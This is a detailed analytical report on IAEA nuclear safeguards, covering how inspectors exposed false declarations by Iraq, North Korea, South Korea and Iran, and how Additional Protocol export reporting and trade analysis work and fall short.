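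Inspectors also wiped surfaces at Tarmiya with cloths and had laboratories analyse the particles. This technique, swipe sampling, was new to the IAEA. The particles included traces of nuclear material, which did not fit the Iraqi explanation of the plant. Microscopic dust is much harder to remove than machines, which staff can clear from a hall in a few days.

Iraq still denied that it had tried to design a weapon. In September 1991 a source inside the country revealed where officials were temporarily keeping programme documents, and the tip reached the inspectors before the documents could be moved. They proved that Iraq had worked on a weapon, but Iraq did not acknowledge the purpose of its weapon laboratory at Al Atheer until 1995, three years after inspectors destroyed it.

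Iraq's declarations grew from one page in 1991 to several thousand by about 1997. Baute describes consistency checks as a powerful tool, since every discrepancy between areas of a declaration gave inspectors a question to ask. But progress depended on reaching people who knew the answers. Hooper estimates that resolving the centrifuge questions took about four years and would have taken four months if Iraq had made the right engineers available at the start.

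### What routine export reports would have shown

Iraq made almost everything for electromagnetic separation itself and kept the work secret even from most of its own officials. Its centrifuge work required purchases abroad, and Baute says Iraq bought "everywhere whatever they could buy". Supplier states did not yet report equipment exports to the IAEA, so the agency had no list of exports in which it could have noticed these purchases.

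The clearest example is a filament winding machine, which winds fibre and resin into strong, light tubes. Iraq wanted it for centrifuge rotors. A supplier had sold the machine and it was on its way when the 1990 sanctions stopped it. An Austrian company then bought it cheaply, and inspectors eventually found it in a warehouse a couple of kilometres from the IAEA's headquarters. Resin samples from the machine exactly matched the rotors the inspectors had confiscated in Iraq.

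An export report on this sale would have shown an order that did not fit Iraq's declaration, which listed no enrichment plant. One such machine proves little, because factories also use these machines to make pressure tanks and pipes. Several centrifuge-related orders to suppliers in different countries would have been much harder to explain.

Export reports would probably have missed other purchases. Hooper recalls that the equipment whose makers the inspectors publicly named was not under export controls, so a duty to report controlled exports would not have covered it. Lower technical thresholds would have covered machines just below the existing ones, but not types of machine that were on no control list. A second winding machine reached the region through several countries, including some in Asia. The first exporter's report would have named the first buyer, and Iraq would not have appeared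 unless each later seller had also reported. Reports would probably also have missed the centrifuge design that Iraq obtained, which had been stolen from a German engineer, because drawings do not pass through customs as machines do.

After the war, the inspectors in effect reconstructed the missing export reports from the machines they found. They noted each relevant machine's model and serial number and wrote to the manufacturer through its government, asking when it had sold the machine and what else it had sold to Iraq. If the firm had delivered five machines and the inspectors had seen one, they went back and asked for the other four. Baute says this worked extremely well, but the inspectors had to find one machine before they knew which company to ask. Routine export reports would have given them the suppliers' figures in advance.

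It is uncertain how much sooner reports would have revealed the programme. Baute believes that open sources in the late 1980s contained clear signs of Iraq's interest in centrifuges. He thinks the IAEA could have established that something was going on even with the rights it already had, but would have learned only part of what Iraq was doing. The first official questions would then have come perhaps two years before the 1991 inspections, but they would have been about centrifuges, not the magnets at Tarmiya.

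The IAEA argued in its *Bulletin* that Iraq could not have developed most of its secret activities in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha if inspectors had had the wider access that the Additional Protocol later provided. This is plausible for Tuwaitha, because inspectors would have had grounds to enter buildings next to those they already knew. It is less convincing for Tarmiya, where somebody would first have had to suspect the site. There is also little reason to think that Iraq would have completed a wider declaration honestly, given what it declared in April 1991. Such a declaration would have helped mainly by giving inspectors more statements to check.

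### North Korea's first declaration

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 and had 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force. It did so on 10 April 1992, nearly five years late (Fischer, 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*). It had started up a reactor at Yongbyon, its main nuclear centre, in 1986, and by April 1992 it had also built most of a plant there to separate plutonium from used fuel. According to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994), US intelligence had spotted the reactor under construction in the early or mid-1980s, and the press reported a suspected separation plant in 1989.

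North Korea sent its initial report on 4 May 1992, almost four weeks before the deadline. The report was frank in many ways. The IAEA had officially known only of a small Soviet-supplied research reactor and a test assembly, and the report added the Yongbyon reactor, a fuel factory, the separation plant and two much larger reactors under construction. One of these, due for completion in 1995, could have produced 40 to 50 kg of plutonium a year.

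The doubtful part of North Korea's declaration was its statement that it had separated plutonium at the new plant only once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods. The usual figure is about 90 grams, though Albright gives about 100. Either amount is little more than 1% of a significant quantity, so by North Korea's account the operation was only an experiment.

Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, visited within days. Officials told him that their scientists had separated a few grams in the 1970s and had gone from that experiment to a full-sized plant without building a pilot plant. He found the building about 80% complete, with about 40% of the equipment installed.

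### What the samples showed

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste from its separation. They also swiped the insides of the glove boxes where staff handled the purified plutonium. The IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria and associated laboratories in Europe and the United States analysed the samples. The *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) dates the first inconsistencies to July 1992.

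The swipes revealed when someone had last purified the plutonium. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Purification removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms divided by the number of plutonium-241 atoms still present, the age in years is approximately:

age = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + R)

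R is about 5% for one-year-old plutonium, 10% after two years and 16% after three. According to Albright, the analyses suggested separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, but North Korea had declared only the one in 1990.

Contamination might explain a reading of 1989, because traces of plutonium from the 1970s would add americium and make a sample look older. It could not make plutonium purified in 1990 look as if it had been purified in 1991. Purifying the same plutonium again, however, would remove the americium and give a later date. The dates also do not show how much plutonium each operation produced.

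The isotopes provided a second test. The longer uranium fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of its plutonium that becomes plutonium-240. This share should have been the same in the plutonium and the waste if both had come from the same fuel rods, but it differed, which suggested that North Korea had processed other rods as well. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed and therefore contained more plutonium.

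In a briefing to the Security Council (IAEA, 1993), Blix compared the plutonium and the waste to "two gloves which don't match". The waste implied plutonium that North Korea had not declared, and the declared plutonium implied waste that inspectors had not seen.

North Korea replied that waste from the 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not properly allowed for some parts of the fuel having been irradiated longer than others. Albright reports that some US and IAEA officials thought these explanations could account for a few of the inconsistencies, but not for the glove-box measurements. North Korea provided few operating records to support its version.

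The samples were therefore good evidence that the declaration was false, but they did not establish how much plutonium was undeclared. Inspectors considered whether the extra plutonium had come from the research reactor, in which case it amounted to a few tens of grams at most, or from the Yongbyon reactor, in which case it could be several kilograms. Using intelligence as well as the inspection results, Albright thought that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kg, enough for one or perhaps two weapons.

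### The waste sites and the refused inspection

The waste could be used to settle how much plutonium had been separated, because it is much harder to hide than the plutonium itself. Blix told the Council that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but that separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, separating 100 grams would leave 20 cubic metres, and separating a significant quantity (8 kg) would leave 1,600.

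In the autumn of 1992, US satellite pictures showed two likely waste stores. One was a building about 150 metres from the separation plant. Early pictures showed two storeys but later ones showed only one, because workers had piled earth around the lower floor. Trenches between the building and the plant suggested pipes. IAEA officials had visited the building on 14 September, been told it had a single storey and seen only military equipment. The other site had the pattern of round and square holes typical of waste stores at Soviet-supplied research reactors, and looked very similar to one at Tuwaitha in Iraq that inspectors already knew. Workers had covered the North Korean site with soil and planted trees.

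Accounts differ on when North Korea camouflaged the two sites. A US official told Albright that it did so shortly before inspections began, whereas Blix described pictures from the autumn that showed the outdoor site being covered. If Blix was right, North Korea was still hiding evidence while inspectors were asking about waste.

The IAEA first tried to arrange an informal visit, relying on an earlier North Korean offer to show IAEA officials any site. North Korea answered that both places were military and objected to the use of another country's intelligence. Discussions in Vienna and Pyongyang, and a sixth inspection in January 1993, failed to resolve the matter. On 9 February Blix formally requested a special inspection, the first at an undeclared site.

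The IAEA's board supported the request on 25 February and asked for a report within a month. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the treaty, and on 1 April the board found it in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council called on North Korea to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June but continued to refuse the special inspection. In August it allowed inspectors to do only part of their routine work, as the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993) records.

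In spring 1994 the inspectors lost another way of checking the declaration when North Korea unloaded the Yongbyon reactor. The IAEA wanted to select a few hundred fuel rods from known positions in the core. Testing them would have shown whether the fuel had been there since 1986, as North Korea claimed, or whether the country had replaced an earlier load and separated its plutonium. North Korea removed the rods quickly and offered samples only after the rods were in the storage pond, where inspectors could no longer tell which position each had come from. The Independent reports that Blix saw no way to reconstruct the original arrangement.

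### Months after a declaration, years after the act

The dates show how differently the two cases look depending on where the clock starts.

| | Iraq | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Secret activity | Enrichment during the 1980s | Plutonium separation, apparently in 1989, 1990 and 1991 |
| First outside sign | Centrifuge purchases, visible in open sources in the late 1980s | Intelligence on the reactor in the early or mid-1980s; press reports of a separation plant in 1989 |
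| First evidence from inspectors | May and June 1991 | July 1992 |
| Delay since the secret activity | Several years | About one to three years |
| False declaration | April 1991 | 4 May 1992 |
| Time until exposure | About ten weeks, to the new declaration of early July | Two to three months |

Inspectors worked in Iraq for years before the war without finding its secret programme. Iraq's false declaration after the war was exposed in about ten weeks, roughly as long as North Korea's took. In both countries, inspectors had a specific statement to test and access to places where the evidence contradicted it. But North Korea separated the plutonium before giving the IAEA an initial report, so even if inspectors had found a discrepancy immediately in May 1992, it would have been at least several months after the last suspected operation. North Korea's five-year delay in accepting safeguards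 postponed detection far more than the laboratory work did.

In North Korea, the IAEA took eight to nine months to move from finding the discrepancy to referring the case, about three times as long as it had taken to find the discrepancy. It spent most of that time requesting explanations and access. Blix noted that errors in initial reports are common and that closer investigation usually clears them up, so the agency could not treat the first mismatch as proof. Even the referral did not gain it access to the waste sites, and at the end of 1995 it still could not verify that the initial report was complete.

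### How much was owed to intelligence and unusual access

Declarations arguably contributed little to detection in either case. In Iraq, inspectors succeeded because a defeated government had to admit them everywhere. They also received overhead pictures, information from defectors and a tip that led to the crucial documents. In North Korea, US intelligence knew about the reactor years before the initial report and later supplied the pictures of the waste sites. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1995 that the IAEA's ability to find undeclared activities would depend significantly on states sharing intelligence.

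The objection is largely right for Iraq. Baute considers the defectors' contribution limited relative to the whole, and Hooper says that much of the outside information arrived because the IAEA had asked for it. But no country accepts the terms of resolution 687 voluntarily, so ten weeks under those terms is weak evidence of how fast inspectors would expose a false declaration elsewhere.

The declaration deserves more credit for the detection in North Korea, because the samples contradicted it in July, before the IAEA had the satellite pictures. When North Korea objected to the pictures, the agency answered that the samples and North Korea's own information had already cast doubt on the initial report, and that it therefore could not ignore evidence about waste. Satellites could show a building that resembled a separation plant, but not how often staff had used it. The Office of Technology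 Assessment points out that the United States almost certainly could not have visited the facilities where the IAEA took its samples.

Yet the access in North Korea was unusual too. Hooper says the country accepted swipe sampling voluntarily, two years before it became obligatory. Perricos thinks officials agreed because they did not know how much the swipes could reveal. A government that had followed this case could clean its glove boxes more carefully, restrict sampling, or declare every operation while understating the amounts. Inspectors may therefore need longer than the two to three months they took in North Korea if a state understands the test.

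South Africa, which joined the treaty in 1991, shows how much cooperation it takes to check thoroughly that a declaration is complete. It declared hundreds of kilograms of enriched uranium, and the IAEA had to establish whether its enrichment plant had produced more. The operators had kept detailed records for 15 years. Hooper and his colleagues used these and hand calculators to reconstruct the plant's output, and experts from several countries dated the ink and paper to check for forgery. The inspectors could go anywhere at any time. They had already concluded that South Africa had more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor could need when the government disclosed, in March 1993, that it had built and dismantled nuclear weapons.

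North Korea offered neither comparable records nor access to the waste sites, so the IAEA's board had to judge the declaration partly from another country's pictures, which it saw in a closed meeting in February 1993. Until then the board had held that the agency should not use information that only some states could provide. Hooper regards this change as more important than the support for the special inspection, because the IAEA could then routinely compare any state's declaration with outside information. It still had to wait for governments to offer that information, and only the later Additional Protocol added regular reports of equipment exports.

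## The Additional Protocol: wider declarations and quarterly export reports

In early 1992, while inspectors were still uncovering Iraq's programme, the IAEA's staff proposed that all states be required to report their nuclear exports and that the agency verify the reports. According to Goodman and Stern, in *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*, the staff dropped the verification requirement by June, but the board still refused to make reporting mandatory for all states. Many board members were willing to report voluntarily, however, and the board endorsed a voluntary scheme in February 1993.

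The scheme covered imports and exports of nuclear material and exports of certain equipment, which the board had to list. It borrowed the "trigger list" of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, exporting countries that coordinate their export controls. The list covers equipment made specially for nuclear use, which members export only if the buyer accepts safeguards. The board adopted the list "for reasons of convenience only", but it later became part of the Additional Protocol with little debate.

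Hans Blix complained in 1997 that the reporting scheme was voluntary and that not all states took part. By 2022, 35 states and the European Union had promised to report, but few had sent any reports. Goodman and Stern attribute the lack of reports to the Additional Protocol, which by then required many states to report the same exports.

The protocol came out of a wider review of safeguards that began in December 1993. *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew, 2022) explains that in 1995 the IAEA divided its proposals into those it could carry out under existing agreements and those that needed new legal authority. A committee open to member states negotiated the second group, and the board approved the model protocol on 15 May 1997.

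The committee argued hardest over which manufacturing activities states should declare. Richard Hooper, the former Iraq inspector, told it that some items prove a process for making nuclear material exists, while others only suggest one. Beryllium metal only suggests such a process, because a state can manage without the metal. Tritium, a component of sophisticated weapons, implies that there is nuclear material somewhere. The committee left out both. Its chairman proposed adopting the items everyone accepted and adding others later, but the board has never added any.

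### What a state declares, and when

The protocol asks for a description of a country's nuclear industry, including parts that contain no nuclear material. The text of the EU's *Additional Protocol* (1999), which follows the model, requires declarations of:

- research on the nuclear fuel cycle that the government funds or controls, even without nuclear material
- every building on a nuclear site, with its use, its contents and a map
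- the scale of 15 manufacturing activities listed in Annex I, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes or building hot cells (shielded rooms for handling radioactive material)
- uranium mines, and certain holdings of uranium, thorium and waste outside normal accounting
- exports of the equipment and non-nuclear materials listed in Annex II, such as centrifuge parts and reactor-grade graphite
- general plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years

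The European Atomic Energy Community declares mines and uranium and thorium holdings on behalf of its members. A state need only make "every reasonable effort" to provide information on private research into enrichment or reprocessing.

Under the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), an export report should give the item's paragraph number in Annex II, the manufacturer, serial numbers, the quantity, the export date, and the name and address of the organisation that will use the item. Inspectors in Iraq had to write to manufacturers for this kind of information after finding the machines.

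| Information | Deadline | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| First declaration | 180 days after the protocol takes effect | About six months |
| Annual update | 15 May, covering the previous calendar year | About 16 months |
| Export report | 60 days after the end of the quarter | About five months |
| Confirmation of an import | 60 days after the IAEA asks | About two months from the request |

An item exported on the first day of a quarter can go unreported the longest. If a centrifuge part is shipped on 1 July, the quarter ends 91 days later and the report is due on 29 November, 151 days after shipment. If exports are spread evenly over the quarter and the state always reports on the last permitted day, the average delay is about 106 days.

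This is much slower than the rule for nuclear material, which requires notice of large transfers before shipment. Equipment will usually have arrived before the IAEA hears of it. A five-month delay is too long to stop a single shipment, but it may be tolerable if the buyer needs several years and many deliveries to build an enrichment plant.

The delay is longer for domestic manufacturing. If a factory starts making rotor tubes on 1 January, the state need not declare this until 15 May of the following year. The first export report covers only the part of the quarter after the protocol takes effect, so it leaves out earlier sales. The EU's protocol counts only exports that leave the Community, so member states do not report sales among themselves.

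### From a report to a visit

The protocol also gives inspectors wider rights of entry, called complementary access. The IAEA must not check the declarations "mechanistically or systematically". It can visit any place on a nuclear site to make sure there is no undeclared activity. It can visit other places, such as a factory that makes centrifuge parts, only to resolve a question or an inconsistency. It must normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site that inspectors are already visiting.

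Suppose state A reports that it sent 200 centrifuge rotor tubes to a workshop in state B, which has declared no enrichment work. Both states have protocols in force. The IAEA can ask B to clarify its declarations and confirm the import. If B confirms it, the workshop becomes a location B has identified, so the protocol lets inspectors go there to resolve the question. They can look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and examine production and shipping records.

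If B answers that the tubes never arrived, the IAEA can still ask to take environmental samples at the address. Inspectors may look around and use radiation detectors there only if the samples do not resolve the question. If B says it is unable to provide access, it must try to satisfy the agency at neighbouring places or by other means.

The 24-hour notice is a small part of the total time. A's report may arrive 151 days after the shipment, and B has 60 days to answer the IAEA's request. Even if the IAEA sends that request on the day A's report arrives, B's answer may come seven months after the tubes left. The IAEA must normally also give B a chance to explain the inconsistency before requesting access, but it can skip this step if it thinks the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

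B's confirmation is also less independent than it looks because, according to the guidelines, the IAEA gives B the details A reported, including the quantity and the place of use, when it requests confirmation. A government that wants to hide something can copy the figures and then prepare the workshop for a visit.

### How trade analysts compare the records

In November 2004 the IAEA set up a unit to analyse nuclear trade. Its analysts compare the declarations with each other and with sources that governments did not produce for safeguards. Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* describes one analyst checking quantities, dates, places, suppliers and recipients against national trade statistics and the United Nations' Comtrade database. When she finds an outlier, the IAEA can question the state or send inspectors.

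Customs data cover far more goods than Annex II but describe them much less precisely. Versino, Cojazzi and Contini, in *Understanding nuclear trade*, explain that customs officers worldwide classify goods under about 5,000 headings. Code 9026.20, for example, covers instruments for measuring the pressure of liquids or gases. It includes the transducers used in a centrifuge plant, but also large numbers of ordinary gauges.

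Price can help separate controlled transducers from ordinary trade. Controlled transducers cost around $1,000, so Versino and colleagues kept only the entries, each covering one month's trade between two countries, with an average unit price of $800 to $1,200. This removed most of the ordinary trade and left a small number of entries worth investigating.

The method works best when few items are traded. If a country imports three controlled transducers in a month and nothing else under the code, the average price is about $1,000 and the entry stands out. If it imports two transducers and 98 gauges at $50 each, the average is $69 and the filter removes the entry. A buyer could exploit this by importing many cheap gauges. Records of individual shipments would show the mixture, and some also name the companies, but only some countries release these records.

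The analysts also get information from suppliers. *Unfair Trade* (2009), by Matti Tarvainen, who headed the trade unit, describes a programme that began in 2006 to collect export denials and accounts of suspicious enquiries. By the end of 2007 the IAEA had approached about 20 states, and several were providing information. The programme is based on the assumption that a secret nuclear project has to buy some sensitive goods on the open market and will leave traces there.

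An enquiry can provide much earlier warning than an export report because it comes before the sale. If a firm refuses to sell, its government has no export to report, so the next quarterly report will not mention the buyer. An analyst who hears that five firms have refused the same order can also recognise a procurement effort. But firms and their governments choose whether to tell the IAEA about enquiries.

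The IAEA uses all this information in its evaluation of each state and in its "state-level approach", the safeguards plan for a particular country. Declarations of exports and manufacturing help it judge what a country's industry could make. If local firms already produce rotor tubes, the country has less need to import them and may be able to enrich uranium sooner, so analysts have to pay more attention to the enrichment route.

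### What the comparisons have found

There is little published evidence. Goodman and Stern write that cross-checking exports against imports has helped detect anomalies and start investigations. Trade records have also occasionally helped the IAEA establish when an activity began or stopped, and some of these timelines contradicted other information the agency had received.

They name no country, item or date, and the protocol obliges the IAEA to protect commercial secrets and other confidential information. The agency also promises confidentiality to states in the supplier programme. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how many mismatches led to a visit, how many had innocent explanations, or how long the process usually takes. People with access to the system report that the comparisons produce leads, and it's reasonable to accept this, but there is no public case in which a quarterly export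 report was the first sign of a secret programme.

Export reports may be most useful where the IAEA has little other information. If a state with a protocol sells equipment to a state without one, the seller has to report the sale, so the IAEA learns something about the buyer that the buyer did not have to declare.

### South Korea's experiments

The best-known disclosure under the protocol came from South Korea's first declaration. The country's protocol took effect on 19 February 2004, so the declaration was due by 17 August. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) reports that on 23 August, in connection with that declaration, the government told the agency about undeclared enrichment experiments that it said it had discovered in June.

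Scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had used lasers to separate uranium isotopes. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009), an opinion article that accuses the agency of treating South Korea more leniently than Iran, reports at least ten experiments between 1993 and 2000. The experiments produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. The Irish Times' *South Korea made close to bomb-grade uranium* reports an average enrichment of about 10% and a maximum of 77%.

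South Korea also disclosed that it had separated plutonium in 1982, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program* describes. The amount was 0.7 grams, less than a ten-thousandth of a significant quantity. The disclosure came 22 years after the plutonium work, about 11 years after the first enrichment experiment and about four years after the last.

A duty to report cannot by itself explain the disclosure. South Korea's safeguards agreement, in force since 1975, already required the government to report these activities. The protocol's section on research covers work without nuclear material, but these experiments used uranium. The last one had also ended more than three years before the protocol took effect.

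The new right of access is a more convincing explanation. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that South Korea had rebuffed IAEA inspectors several times in recent years. Under the protocol, inspectors could enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice and take samples. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures* says that the contaminated equipment was still in storage at the research institute, so hiding the experiments had become much riskier.

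The declaration probably also mattered because it forced officials to ask questions by a fixed date. A government cannot describe every building and its contents without consulting the organisations that use them. The Nautilus Institute writes that the research institute did not tell its ministry about the enrichment until late June 2004, and seems to have thought it could conceal the work because the amount was so small. If the government really had not known, it may have learned of the experiments through preparing the declaration, before the IAEA heard of them.

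The two effects cannot be separated by timing because the duty to declare and the right of access began on the same day. But if the institute had been asked for a declaration while inspectors had no right of access, it would have had much the same reason to stay silent as before. With access but no declaration, inspectors might eventually have found the equipment, but they would have had to choose the right building.

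After the disclosure, IAEA inspectors made three trips within months, according to the Arms Control Association. In November the board called the failure to report a matter of serious concern, but noted that the quantities were not significant and that there was no indication that the experiments had continued. The South Korean case shows that a first declaration can reveal old, small-scale work by a government willing to cooperate. A government with an active weapons programme would have far more to lose by disclosing it.

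### Libya's suppliers

Libya had such a programme, which became public in December 2003. It bought centrifuge technology from a network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, with suppliers and middlemen in several countries. Tarvainen writes that some governments had been following signs of undeclared activity in Libya for some time. The IAEA had also detected weak signs but did not know whether they mattered.

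He gives no date for these indications, so the delay between the first sign and the disclosure is unknown. The intelligence that exposed the network did not come from routine reporting. Khan's network could avoid export reports because a government can report only the exports it knows about. Tarvainen points to free-trade zones, where controls may be minimal and the authorities may not know what passes through. Officials who are involved in the trade will not declare it.

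Wider membership of the protocol would have helped only partly. A government would have had to report exports of centrifuge parts made in its country, but it could have done so only if it recognised the parts and knew they were leaving. A false description on the customs form could conceal the parts in both the export report and the customs statistics. And if a middleman gave an innocent buyer's address, the government would have reported the wrong destination in good faith.

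The network still had to approach legitimate firms for some of its materials and machines, so the IAEA set up the trade unit and asked suppliers about enquiries. In Tarvainen's view, safeguards declarations do not contain the kind of data needed to analyse such networks. He also noted in 2009 that Nuclear Suppliers Group members told each other which exports they had refused, but did not regularly tell the IAEA.

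### A list from the 1990s

The equipment list in Annex II has stayed the same since 1997, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group has revised its own list many times. In *Considerations of the Model Additional Protocol Annexes*, Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues (2023) identify ten of the group's additions that are missing from Annex II. One is a type of shut-off valve for enrichment plants, added in 2007. A member government may therefore have a licence file on a shipment of these valves but no duty to report it to the IAEA.

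Annex II also leaves out dual-use equipment. Iraq's filament winding machine would still not appear in an export report, even though the Nuclear Suppliers Group now controls such machines. A state that used one to make centrifuge rotors would have to declare the manufacturing, but the state hiding the work would be the one making the declaration. Annex II does not cover exports of technology such as drawings either, so a stolen centrifuge design like the one Iraq obtained would not appear in a report.

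Reports can be incomplete even when nobody intends to deceive. Sevini and colleagues mention states that do not declare components because they think the requirement covers only complete plants, or because the buyer is a laboratory. Kovacic, Cain and colleagues (2017), in *Tools and Methodologies to Support Implementation of the IAEA’s Additional Protocol*, add that the responsible authority may not know about a university laboratory or a private firm making nuclear components.

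Analysts can check a quarterly report of "nothing to declare" against customs data. If the data show exports, an official may simply not have known about them, which would indicate poor administration rather than diversion. Missing or late reports are harder to use because they contain no claim to check.

### Proposed remedies and the case against them

The simplest remedy is to replace Annex II with the current trigger list. Sevini and colleagues call this "relatively low-hanging fruit". The protocol allows the IAEA's board to change the annexes on the advice of an expert working group, and a change takes effect after four months without each state having to ratify it. Exporters in the Nuclear Suppliers Group already control these items, so the change should add little work for them.

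The obstacle is political. A committee the board set up in 2005 considered an update along with other proposals, but met six times without agreeing on any recommendation. Some governments fear having to change their laws. States outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group may also resist a list they had no part in writing. To get around this, Goodman and Stern suggest reviving the voluntary scheme, which has a separate list that the board can update. Willing exporters could start at once, but the states most likely to hide something could stay out.

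*Innovation in Safeguards R&D and EU Contributions*, by Janssens, Cojazzi and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre, proposes more ambitious changes. The IAEA would include dual-use goods in its checks, and states would declare imports more systematically. Routine import declarations would give the agency two reports of each transaction. These declarations would also be harder to falsify than today's confirmations if the importer had to file before seeing the exporter's figures.

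Janssens and colleagues acknowledge two objections. Companies worry that detailed reports could expose commercial secrets, and inspectors may have no practical way to check whether a country has bought or made a particular item. The protocol's confidentiality rules partly address the first. The second is more serious for dual-use goods because most sales are innocent, and reporting every pressure gauge or machine tool would make the few that matter hard to find. Janssens and colleagues prefer targeted searches of trade data and do not expect states to declare all such imports. They argue that better analysis would do more to reveal secret activities than longer declarations would.

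This seems right for dual-use goods, but it is a weak argument against updating the trigger list, because there are few innocent reasons to buy the items on it. For goods with many civil uses, the IAEA would probably gain more from learning about orders that suppliers have already refused as suspicious. Reporting those orders also depends on trust, because a company may not want its government or a foreign official to know who its customers are.

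To help prevent incomplete reports, the US government and the IAEA have developed software that uses a series of yes-or-no questions to determine whether officials must declare an activity. Kovacic and colleagues also recommend regular searches of company websites, scientific journals and local news. These measures can help an honest authority find a forgotten laboratory, but they don't prevent deliberate concealment.

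A longer list would help the IAEA less in states that have no protocol. In 2023 these made up about a quarter of the states with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, including a couple with substantial nuclear industries. The IAEA can still learn what these states buy from other countries' export reports, but it cannot use the protocol to make them confirm a purchase or admit inspectors to the buyer's address. A state can also apply the protocol for a time and then stop, as Iran did.

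## Iran: late notice, continuous monitoring and the loss of both reports and access

Iran has applied the Additional Protocol twice without formally bringing it into force. The IAEA's quarterly board report *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) dates these periods to December 2003–February 2006 and January 2016–February 2021. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025) dates the agency's first investigation of undeclared nuclear work in Iran to 2002–2015 and a second to the years since 2019. Over two decades, Iran went from sparse reporting to unusually dense monitoring, and then to almost no reports or access.

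### The uranium Iran imported in 1991

In 1991 Iran bought natural uranium from China as 1,000 kg of uranium hexafluoride, 400 kg of uranium tetrafluoride and 400 kg of uranium dioxide. Iran did not report the import, although its safeguards agreement had been in force since 1974. It acknowledged the purchase only in February 2003, when the IAEA was already asking about other secret work.

The agency had received no notice from the supplier either. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992. In November 1991 it promised to report its nuclear exports to the IAEA, but only those above one effective kilogram, the same threshold that INFCIRC/153 sets for advance notice. For natural uranium, one effective kilogram is 10,000 kg. The three compounds contained about 1,330 kg of uranium, or 0.13 effective kilograms, so China's promise did not cover the shipment.

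Iran later argued that the threshold excused it too. The IAEA disagreed, because the threshold applies to advance notice of a transfer, while inventory change reports have no minimum. Iran should have reported the uranium within about 60 days of receiving it.

If China had filed an ordinary export report on the same timetable, the IAEA could have found within about half a year that a shipment had no matching receipt. The report would also have identified the material. Uranium hexafluoride, which turns to gas when heated, is the compound that centrifuges enrich. It has hardly any other large-scale use, and Iran had declared no enrichment plant. Although the amount was small, with less than 5 kg of uranium-235 in a tonne, the agency could have asked in 1992 about enrichment.

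Iran might have given the same excuse then, but the uranium would have been recorded and inspectors would have counted it every year. Iran turned most of the tetrafluoride into uranium metal in 2000 and used some of the hexafluoride to test centrifuges in 1999 and 2002. With the uranium on record, it would have had to explain the missing material or find uranium elsewhere.

After Iran declared the imported material in 2003, inspectors found that 1.9 kg of uranium hexafluoride was missing from two small cylinders. Iran blamed leaking valves. In August inspectors took samples at a workshop in Tehran, the Kalaye Electric Company, and found particles of enriched uranium, although Iran had renovated the building. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with the imported gas. Iran had hidden the import for twelve years, but its false explanation for the missing gas lasted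 about eight months after the material entered the accounts.

### How early a state must declare a new plant

Iran left its stock of 1991 uranium out of its reports. Disputes over new plants, however, are usually about timing, because a state can hide a building for years and still claim that it was about to declare it. Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements, the technical annex to a safeguards agreement, sets the deadline. The original version required design information "normally not later than 180 days" before the plant was due to receive nuclear material. A government could therefore build an enrichment plant in secret without breaking any rule, provided it told the IAEA half a year before starting it up.

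The IAEA's board changed the rule in 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq. Under the modified Code 3.1, a state must provide design information as soon as it decides to build a plant or authorises its construction, whichever comes first, and add details as the design develops. Each state had to accept the new wording in its own annex, and Iran did so only in 2003.

Natanz had already shown why the date mattered. In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site there. In February 2003 Iran showed the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, a pilot enrichment plant close to completion and underground halls for a much larger one. Iran fed uranium gas into the first centrifuge on 25 June 2003. Counting back exactly 180 days would have put the deadline in late December 2002, but the rule said "normally", and the agency's June 2003 report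 did not list Natanz among Iran's failures. The agency did count the unreported uranium as a failure, although it posed much less of a threat than a large enrichment plant.

At Fordow, near the city of Qom, the two versions of the rule set deadlines years apart. Iran told the IAEA about the plant, its second for enrichment and built inside a mountain, on 21 September 2009. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France made it public and said that their intelligence services had been following it for years. Iran said that it had decided to build the plant in the second half of 2007, and it began enriching uranium there in December 2011. The design information was therefore due in 2007 under the modified rule but not until about June 2011 under the original one, so Iran could claim that it had reported the plant almost two years early.

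Iran relied on the original rule. It had announced in March 2007 that it would no longer follow the modified version, which its parliament had never ratified. The IAEA replied, and still maintains, that a state cannot change its Subsidiary Arrangements alone. The agency's legal argument is strong, since Iran's safeguards agreement requires both sides to agree to any change. But winning that argument would not have exposed Fordow, which Western intelligence had found. Western governments believed that Iran declared the site only after realising that they knew about it.

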